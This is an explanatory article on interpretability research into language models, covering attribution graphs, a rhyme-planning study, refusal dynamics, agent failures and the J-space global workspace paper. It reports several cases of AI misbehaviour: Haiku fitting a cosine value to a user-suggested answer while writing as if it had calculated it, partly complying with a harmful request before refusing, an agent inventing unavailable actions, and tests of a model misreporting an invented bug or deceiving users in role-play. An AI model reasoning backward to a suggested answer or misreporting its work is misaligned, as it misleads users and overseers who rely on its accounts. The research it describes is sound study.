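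But the synonym swap worked only when the researchers set those features to about six times their usual strength, which suggests that the groups of features they identified were incomplete. The link from finding an opposite to the idea of largeness also seemed to depend on changes in where attention heads attended. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they omit this connection, the most interesting one.

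Models must also avoid giving an intermediate result as the answer. Haiku correctly completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 made "9" more likely as the next token, which would have been wrong. But features that responded to the type of expression activated other features that used the 9 as an intermediate step. The same addition features can therefore help with many calculations, if something else in the context determines how their result is used.

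### A rhyme planned before its line

To test continuity, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise until the last word, then look for one that rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features also influenced words in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which contributed to the choice of "like" and helped set up a phrase that could end in "rabbit".

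When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green". The same change at any other token had no effect. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The line's meaning could be quite strained as a result. For example, after "There once was a bot named Claude", one altered version continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

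This is direct evidence that continuity can depend on a specific representation inside the model. Before the line begins, the model represents the line's ending, and attention heads at later positions can read that representation as the model produces each word. The text alone wouldn't have shown this, because "rabbit" appears only at the end. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. A line of verse is also short, and this result doesn't show that a model keeps a similar representation of the culprit in a detective story for twenty pages.

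In many graphs, Lindsey and colleagues noticed two other patterns that could help with longer passages. The same feature is often active at many neighbouring tokens, with much the same connections at each, which may maintain a stable representation of the context. Models also tend to store important information at punctuation marks and line breaks. The researchers did not test whether either pattern keeps a long response on topic.

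Reasoning that reads smoothly can be misleading about the computation behind it. In another case, Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, apparently because 5 × 0.8 is 4, and continued as if it had calculated that value. Inhibiting the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. The conclusion had helped to determine an earlier step, so an account of what makes reasoning coherent can't assume that the model computed the steps in the order it wrote them.

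### Finishing a sentence or refusing

A model can also have conflicting tendencies within one response. Lindsey and colleagues examined a case in which Haiku began to comply with a harmful request, then refused after finishing a sentence.

Before Haiku restated the request in its own words, its features for the dangerous subject and for a request for instructions were active, but most of its features for harmful requests were not. The researchers suspected that it had failed to connect the subject with the request. Activating a feature for the combination could make Haiku refuse immediately, while activating features for the subject alone never made refusal the most likely outcome. So the separate parts had worked, but the model hadn't combined their information in time.

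Even after the model had recognised the request, it had only about a 5% chance of breaking off at once to refuse. Otherwise it would complete the explanation it had begun, and as the sentence went on, the grammar allowed fewer ways to break off. After the full stop, features for harmful requests and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted the word "However", and the model then refused.

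Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay to many features that press the model to keep its grammar and meaning consistent and to finish what it has started. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious in the research paper. Much of their evidence comes from the probabilities of alternative words at each point, and they call these "broadly consistent" with this explanation. They also suppressed the features for new sentences. Haiku then mostly refused without first writing "However" if they held attention fixed, but went on complying if they let attention change. They concluded that the key mechanism worked through attention and was missing from their graphs.

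Even so, the case shows that a response can be grammatical and stay on topic while features for refusing and features for continuing push the model toward opposite outcomes. Lindsey and colleagues found some kind of parallel mechanism in almost every prompt they studied, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. Coherent text therefore doesn't require every part of the model to promote the same outcome, although it does require some way to keep conflicts between parts from disrupting the sentence.

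### What the graphs leave out

These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error nodes are one reason. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the small model. In one case, the model refused a deliberately garbled request, and nearly all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see that features for refusal were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

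The graphs also leave out why attention heads attend where they do. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model found that word because it followed "Aunt", which older work on induction heads explains. In a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking option B as correct, but didn't show how they came to do so. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

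The graphs also don't show inactive features, which can matter a great deal. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and they are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about a famous person such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them. Haiku then answers partly because the features for declining are inactive, and a graph of active features leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to know what to look for.

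Each graph explains only one token of one response. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture for each graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The two sentences about leaves come to roughly 35 tokens, so tracing all of them would take about 35 to 70 hours. Someone would still have to work out how the 35 graphs relate to one another.

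### Which of these limits might last

Several of these limits look like engineering problems. People could share the work of reading graphs with AI systems, and better transcoders should reduce the errors. Attention is harder, because an attention score depends on a query and a key together. Researchers would have to attribute each score to pairs of features, and if 235 features are active at each of two positions, there are about 55,000 pairs to consider for every head. Ameisen and colleagues hope to simplify this by finding interpretable features for attention as well, and nothing suggests that this is impossible.

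Larger transcoders capture more of the computation but tend to divide it into narrower pieces, which makes it harder to find what different responses have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Features at several levels of generality might help. But if the right level always depends on the question, as Williams and colleagues would expect, no improvement will produce one set of parts that suits every question.

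The stand-in may also produce the same output as the model by a different mechanism. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer. This simplifies the graph, but if the model contains this mutual reinforcement, the graph omits one of the ways the model's parts work together.

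Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch by intervening on the stand-in and the model in the same way. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that their treatment of rescaling is to blame, which would make the mismatch at least partly an engineering problem.

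The best candidate for a principled limit on interpretability is the size of a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and say that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. If so, an explanation exists but is too large for anyone to understand. But their graphs were large partly because the features were too narrow, so the researchers had to group them by hand. Better features might make the graphs smaller. It is too early to tell how much of their size comes from the model and how much from the method.

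### From one prompt to many

A general account of coherence needs connections that hold in every conversation. The transcoder supplies some, because the weights between its features are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of these connections among features active on two-digit sums. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for answers ending in 5.

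Outside arithmetic, the connections are mostly hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, even though it has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out many such weights by favouring pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two will seldom be active together, so the filter will tend to remove that connection too, even though it could help explain why a model's parts don't disrupt each other.

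*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced software that lets anyone make these graphs for popular models with public weights. Other groups have changed the method itself. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented a version for image models that avoids the problem of attention. It connects features in the residual stream at one layer directly to features at the next, and averages each feature over all the patches of the image. For one image classifier, the resulting circuits had an average faithfulness of 94.1% across circuit sizes, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of neurons.

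Averaging across positions simplifies the analysis, but it leaves out how information moves between them. Neighbouring patches of an image often contain much the same information, so averaging them loses little. But much of a text's meaning depends on word order, and averaging would remove the difference between a clue in the first paragraph and its solution in the last.

### Behaviour spread over many tokens

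Models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, "reasoning emerges that we cannot yet trace".

There has been progress on the simpler question of which parts of the prompt a long passage depends on. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed FlashTrace, a method that analyzes a whole span of output at once instead of repeating the analysis for each token. When a model writes down an intermediate result during long reasoning and then uses it, ordinary methods attribute too much to that result and too little to the words in the prompt that led to it. FlashTrace is designed to trace the result's influence back to the prompt. It could help show which instructions a long answer depends on, but it identifies only words in the input, not the features or circuits that connect them to the answer.

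The difficulties increase when a model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions and reacting to the results. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a model that navigated live websites. At each step the prompt listed the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. Often it seemed to have committed to a sensible strategy and acted consistently with it, even though the strategy didn't suit the site.

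Aghzal and colleagues looked for the components responsible for the model's invented actions and did not find a small set. When they adjusted groups of attention heads and MLP layers, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Changing some single components produced invalid actions, but these were gibberish, unlike the plausible mistakes the model makes by itself.

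Patching showed that the list of actions in the prompt mattered, but not which property of the list caused the model's error. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from the record of its own actions, so corrupting the list made no difference.

Patching also needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, like the singular and plural versions of the leaf sentence, but here every action changes the page and adds to the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the valid action the model had chosen, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs were too different to compare. This undermines the standard test for a circuit in the tasks where continuity matters most, though better tools may solve the problem, perhaps by using simulated websites that researchers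 can reset.

Aghzal and colleagues had more success with prediction. A simple classifier that read the residual stream at the end of the prompt predicted fairly well whether the next action would be invented, scoring 0.80 where 0.5 is chance. Shifting the activations along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This is useful control, and it suggests that the failure begins before the model starts writing its response. But the same shift lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt presented the actions, so the direction depended partly on the format. The study tested one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the failures of larger agents may be easier or harder to trace.

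## Evidence for a shared format that many circuits use

The direction Aghzal and colleagues used to correct an agent's mistakes lost much of its effect when they changed how the prompt presented the actions. A general account of coherence needs directions that depend less on the prompt, ideally a set that does the same job in every conversation. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding such a set in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Many different circuits seem to use this small set of directions to pass on their results. The paper is the most direct attempt so far to find structure above the level of single circuits.

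### Global workspace theory

The idea came from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that goes back to a 1988 book by Bernard Baars. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. When information enters a shared workspace, the workspace broadcasts it to all the processors, and the person can then talk about it, reason with it and put it to new uses. The workspace can hold little information at once, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe another sign of the workspace, which they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity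 either dies away or jumps into a sustained state across much of the brain.

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the theory's claims about function and take no position on whether language models feel anything. The claims about function bear directly on coherence. If circuits write their results in a form that other circuits can read, that would help explain how they work together.

### The Jacobian lens

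People can usually put into words whatever is in the workspace. So Gurnee and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for activity inside Claude that disposes it to say particular words, immediately or later.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer spreads through the rest of the network and alters the stream at the end, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number at the end changes for a small change in each number at the start. The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand short texts and took the average:

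Jₗ = E[∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

Here hₗ(t) is the stream at layer l and token t, z(t′) is the stream near the end of the network at the same token or a later one, and E means the average over all such pairs of tokens and all the texts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step:

readout = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

The function norm rescales the result, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into numbers that sum to one. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say.

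The averaging matters because a table from a single text would mix up what an activation does in general with what it does in that text. Suppose some activity represents a spider. It may make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "cobweb" more likely in a story about an attic. Over a thousand texts, such effects should largely average out, leaving the effect the activity has in most contexts, which is to make the model more likely to say "spider". But the average is not exact for any particular prompt.

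Two similar tools existed before the J-lens. The logit lens leaves out the Jacobian and treats the middle layers as if they used the same directions as the last one, so it often gives meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the model's final output, and it tends to show the answer without the steps before it. On a prompt where the model had to get from Mars to "red", the tuned lens listed "red" from about a third of the way through the network, while the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens does more than predict the output. On all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word but the best at finding known intermediate steps.

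### The J-space

At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so combining enough of these vectors can produce almost any activation. Saying that an activation is made of J-lens vectors therefore means little unless the number of vectors is limited.

In practice, only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most. They split each activation into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. They find the component with a search that adds one vector at a time. Different combinations can approximate the same activation, so this decomposition, too, has alternatives, though the experiments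 below don't all depend on it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A readable list of words is not evidence that the model uses them. To test that, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the network:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V contains the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, V⁺h gives the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. The part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors doesn't change.

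Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

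Lindsey and colleagues had done something similar when they replaced Texas features with California features, but they found those features by tracing the particular prompts. The J-lens vectors came from a thousand unrelated texts, so nobody had fitted them to the questions.

The same procedure worked on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of the new line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was already affecting the words leading up to it. In another test, Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the English "big" for "long" made it answer with the Chinese word for "long".

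Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had an answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked by inserting the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" vector contained a little of "8".

The other worry is that the evidence is circular, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so changing them should change what it says. Any direction that represents spiders might work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split it into a J-space component, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the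 J-space component changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

This is probably the best experiment in the paper. Most of the direct effect on this kind of reasoning comes from the small part of the model's spider representation that is in the shared format, its J-space component. The difference was even larger in a similar test with questions such as "think of a sport and name it". Swapping the J-space component of a concept brought the new word into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

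### One swap and several questions

If many circuits use the same format, one change should affect them all in the appropriate way. Claude correctly answers questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when researchers replaced France with China inside the model, in the same way for each question, the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same swap would not have changed all four answers.

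The results were more mixed when Gurnee and colleagues tested sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries, the category of the France example, accounted for 42 of the 76 successes at normal strength, in 48 trials. The swap worked sometimes for months, rarely for animals and in none of the 48 trials for number words.

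Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The researchers suggest two possible reasons why swaps failed with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words. If the first is right, fewer circuits share the format than the France example suggests. The second would be a defect in the lens, which a better lens might fix.

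### Tasks that go around the J-space

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, followed by a question or an instruction, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
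| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question nearly every time and had little effect on the last two. The swap didn't alter the passages, so the model could still have read the language from them. It did so when continuing the text but not when naming the language. The J-lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so a concept can be in the J-space without affecting the task.

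Sometimes information appears in the J-space only when the model is asked about it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude text with lines of a fixed width. When asked to continue the text, Claude broke its own line at roughly the right column, though no numbers appeared in the J-lens and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". So the model can use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task.

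The researchers call tasks that bypass the J-space "automatic", by analogy with human habits. They admit that they can't predict whether a new task will bypass it, so for now calling a task automatic mostly restates that it bypasses the J-space.

### What a model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space. At every token, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's projection onto each. They left out the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the deletion would disturb its reasoning and not its output. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero when the deletion covered the widest range of layers. At most positions in ordinary text, the deletion disturbed next-token prediction much less.

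They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. It could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It got much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions and sonnets, and fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact. Its performance on school mathematics problems held up better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps could partly replace the J-space.

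The model's fluency after the ablation doesn't show that coherence is independent of the J-space, because summaries and sonnets are among the tasks that most need continuity. When the ablation changed a prediction in ordinary text, the text was still grammatical, but the new word was usually plausible in general and wrong for that context. For instance, it no longer matched the subject of a clinical paper, or the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

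The evidence from longer writing is mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe their own experience or an imagined person's, ablating J-space vectors made the descriptions flat and mechanical, while stories stayed coherent and lost only a little quality. However, they limited this ablation to the first third of the J-space's layers, because deleting more vectors or working in later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed. Longer writing may depend on the J-space, or any large enough disturbance may make it incoherent.

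### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with directions for things it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it behaves when it isn't asked to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5. They stopped ten thousand tasks partway through, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it only to give a reflection based on ethical principles. They then tested it without the question.

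In one test, the model had to summarise its progress in a task where the transcript showed an agent inventing a software bug. The average score, where 1 means presenting the invention as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words connected with ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22 but didn't affect the original model. In a second test, of role-play with hidden instructions to deceive the user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it only to 0.23. The ablation also made the original model worse, so part of that rise may be unrelated to the training.

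A successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than another readable list of words. But the second test suggests that the J-space doesn't carry everything the training changed.

### Where the J-space is

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's depth. The J-lens gives mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92 it lists concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word. In the middle range, the top concept also tends to stay the same from one token to the next, as one would expect of something that helps keep a text on topic.

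The noise in the early layers could mean that the J-space is empty there or that the lens can't read it. An experiment without the lens gives some support to the boundary. The researchers fed the model a blend of two countries' names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38 it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

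### How much it can hold

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. Several of these vectors can reflect a single idea. For example, when Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words to see how many it could hold. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any comma, and only one or two in any layer. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When the category changed, say from animals to colours, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

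The J-space seems to hold something more like a topic than a set of independent items. This is the closest the paper comes to describing a mechanism for staying on topic, although sticking to a list of animals is much simpler than sticking to an argument.

The model can also use the J-space for something unrelated to its output. While Claude copied a sentence about a painting, the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", and the model copied the sentence correctly. It could hold two concepts at the same token fairly easily, but a concept and a calculation rarely shared one. At tokens where one of them was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The model largely avoided the conflict by using different tokens for each.

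### How widely it connects

A format that many circuits use should have unusually wide connections. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions. The middle layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but no more strongly to the directions that individual neurons write to than to random ones. They also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for 60 to 65% of neurons in the middle layers, compared with roughly 15% earlier in the network. Neurons read from the J-space most in its early layers and write to it most in its later ones. Anthropic's factor of about a hundred for some parts of the network refers to how many components connect to the directions, not how strongly a layer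 responds.

Attention heads carry the J-space from one token to another. The researchers picked out the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately, then switched them off. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens stayed there, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. But when the researchers inserted a concept into the prompt and asked the model to identify it, its success rate fell from 54% to 9%.

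### What a common format explains

If sixteen circuits each stored their results in a different way, the network would need 240 translations for every circuit to use every other circuit's results. With a shared format, each circuit only has to write in it and read from it. This explains why the parts fit together, which a catalogue of circuits doesn't, and it goes some way towards the composition principle that Kelly asked for. It also predicted the results of swaps in questthat nobody had used to construct the J-lens. The shared format is a much bigger counterexample than induction heads to the view that no general description of coherence can be accurate, even if the swaps often fail.

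This explanation covers only part of coherence. In the leaf example, "pigment" might well be in the J-space as the model writes its second sentence, but the need for a plural verb probably isn't. Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. In one test, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared in the J-lens. The model must therefore combine grammar and subject matter somewhere else, or by some other means.

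The J-space also contains the results of calculations but leaves out much of how the model performs them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens listed 21, then 42, then 49, each at a later layer. When the researchers swapped these values, later circuits used the replacements. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 did the same for 133. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also changed the answer to 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space. The researchers also drew an attribution graph for this sum with J-lens vectors as its nodes, and most of the influence on the answer flowed through parts of the computation that these vectors did not capture. Explaining how the model adds would still require studying its circuits.

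The J-lens also can't show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "dog", "man" and "bite", a reader can't tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model organises its concepts in a way the lens misses. If so, describing that organisation is a large part of explaining coherence, because a paragraph can mention all the right things and still make no sense.

Some of these gaps look like engineering limits. For example, the original lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it has none for "photosynthesis" or "Tchaikovsky". The researchers built a second version with vectors for whole words by averaging the model's activity just before each word would naturally come next. Using this version to exchange Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, they changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. This version sometimes gives the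 answer too early, as the tuned lens does, but it shows that the restriction to single tokens is not fundamental.

### Whether the J-space is really a workspace

Neel Nanda, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, independently replicated some of its findings on a model with public weights. So at least those findings don't depend on something peculiar to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues have also released their code, which makes it easier for others to test the rest.

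Dehaene and Naccache called the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but they listed several differences from the brain. The most important for coherence is that transformers lack the recurrent loops that let activity circulate in the brain and keep a thought going. A transformer can carry a thought forward only through attention or through the text. They note that a stack of layers can imitate a loop to some extent, and that each new token goes back into the model as input. Still, over a long response the model has to bring a thought back into the J-space repeatedly, and the paper doesn't explain what makes it bring back the right one.

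Dehaene and Naccache also objected in their first draft that the paper hadn't shown ignition, meaning that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. The researchers then added the experiment with blended countries. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the experiment points to such a transition, but say it is still unclear whether the limits on the J-space are like those of the human workspace.

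One of their suggestions, which could tell us more about continuity, led to a test in which the last word of a sequence depends on the first. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap. If this result holds, it would be the first direct evidence that the J-space helps connect distant parts of a text.

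Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raised a more basic doubt. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims:

- a privileged set, meaning that the model can report and reason with some of its representations
- a privileged stream, meaning that these representations also form a unified whole
- a global workspace in the full sense, in which the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to each of them.

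They think the paper gives strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. It doesn't show the separate modules that the third claim requires, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Butlin and colleagues doubt the second claim because the J-lens picks out directions with large effects on what the model says. Such directions might well have wide connections even if each worked through its own mechanism and those for arithmetic had little to do with those for creative writing. The results on attention heads are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space. They would be more convinced by heads that carried nearly all of it accurately. They also point out that the true set of accessible concepts is unlikely to match a vocabulary in which "Dog", "dog" and "DOG" are separate entries.

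If the J-space holds a stream rather than a set, what is already there influences what comes in next. Its contents at any moment would then tend to belong together, which could help explain why there seems to be one speaker. The sum that goes from 21 to 42 to 49 suggests that this happens, as does the way a new category replaces the old one. But Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that admits representations to the J-space. If a single mechanism controls all entry and depends on what is already there, it could explain much of a response's coherence. If many unrelated mechanisms control entry, the shared format would explain how circuits can use each other's results, but not why those results add up to one line of thought.

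## Measuring information that only combinations of parts carry

Butlin and colleagues doubted that the contents of the J-space form a unified whole. Researchers can look for unity without the J-lens by recording the activity of many components, ignoring what they represent, and calculating how much can be learned about something from two of them together but not from either alone.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

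Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Y is a fair coin toss, a reliable report of the result gives one bit. With two sources, mutual information gives the total but doesn't show whether the sources repeat or complete each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore divided the total into four terms, a method called partial information decomposition. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. The terms have to satisfy three equations:

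I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), the function that Méloux and colleagues' networks learned. Someone who sees only X₁ still thinks Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁; Y) is 0 bits, and I(X₂; Y) is also 0 bits for the same reason. Someone who sees both knows Y, so X₁ and X₂ together give 1 bit of information about Y. If no term can be negative, the redundant and unique terms must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

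If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of a fair bit Y, each gives 1 bit of information about Y, and together they still give only 1. The whole bit is therefore redundant, and none of it is unique or synergistic.

Most systems mix unique, redundant and synergistic information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the target is a string of three fair bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted version of the third. The other contains the second bit and the key. Together, the sources provide 3 bits of information about the target: the first bit is unique to one source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic.

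### Nineteen ways to divide it

Three equations can't usually determine four unknowns, although in the exclusive-or and copying examples they have only one solution if no term can be negative. For the string of three bits, the equations also allow an answer with no redundancy and no synergy. Researchers therefore have to define one of the terms separately, and they disagree about how. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches.

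For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer took the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, and they defined redundancy as the average of these minimums. A simpler rule takes the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Both rules compare how much information the sources give and ignore whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued early on that Williams and Beer's measure was unsatisfactory, and the dispute came to centre on a simple case in which the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2.

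| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent sources share nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy the equations. The minimum rule looks absurd here because the two bits are unrelated. But the target is also a variable with four possible values, and renaming them A, B, C and D makes no statistical difference. Each source then rules out two of the four letters, and it's no longer obvious that the sources provide different information. Some researchers accept this argument and conclude that intuitions about copying are misleading.

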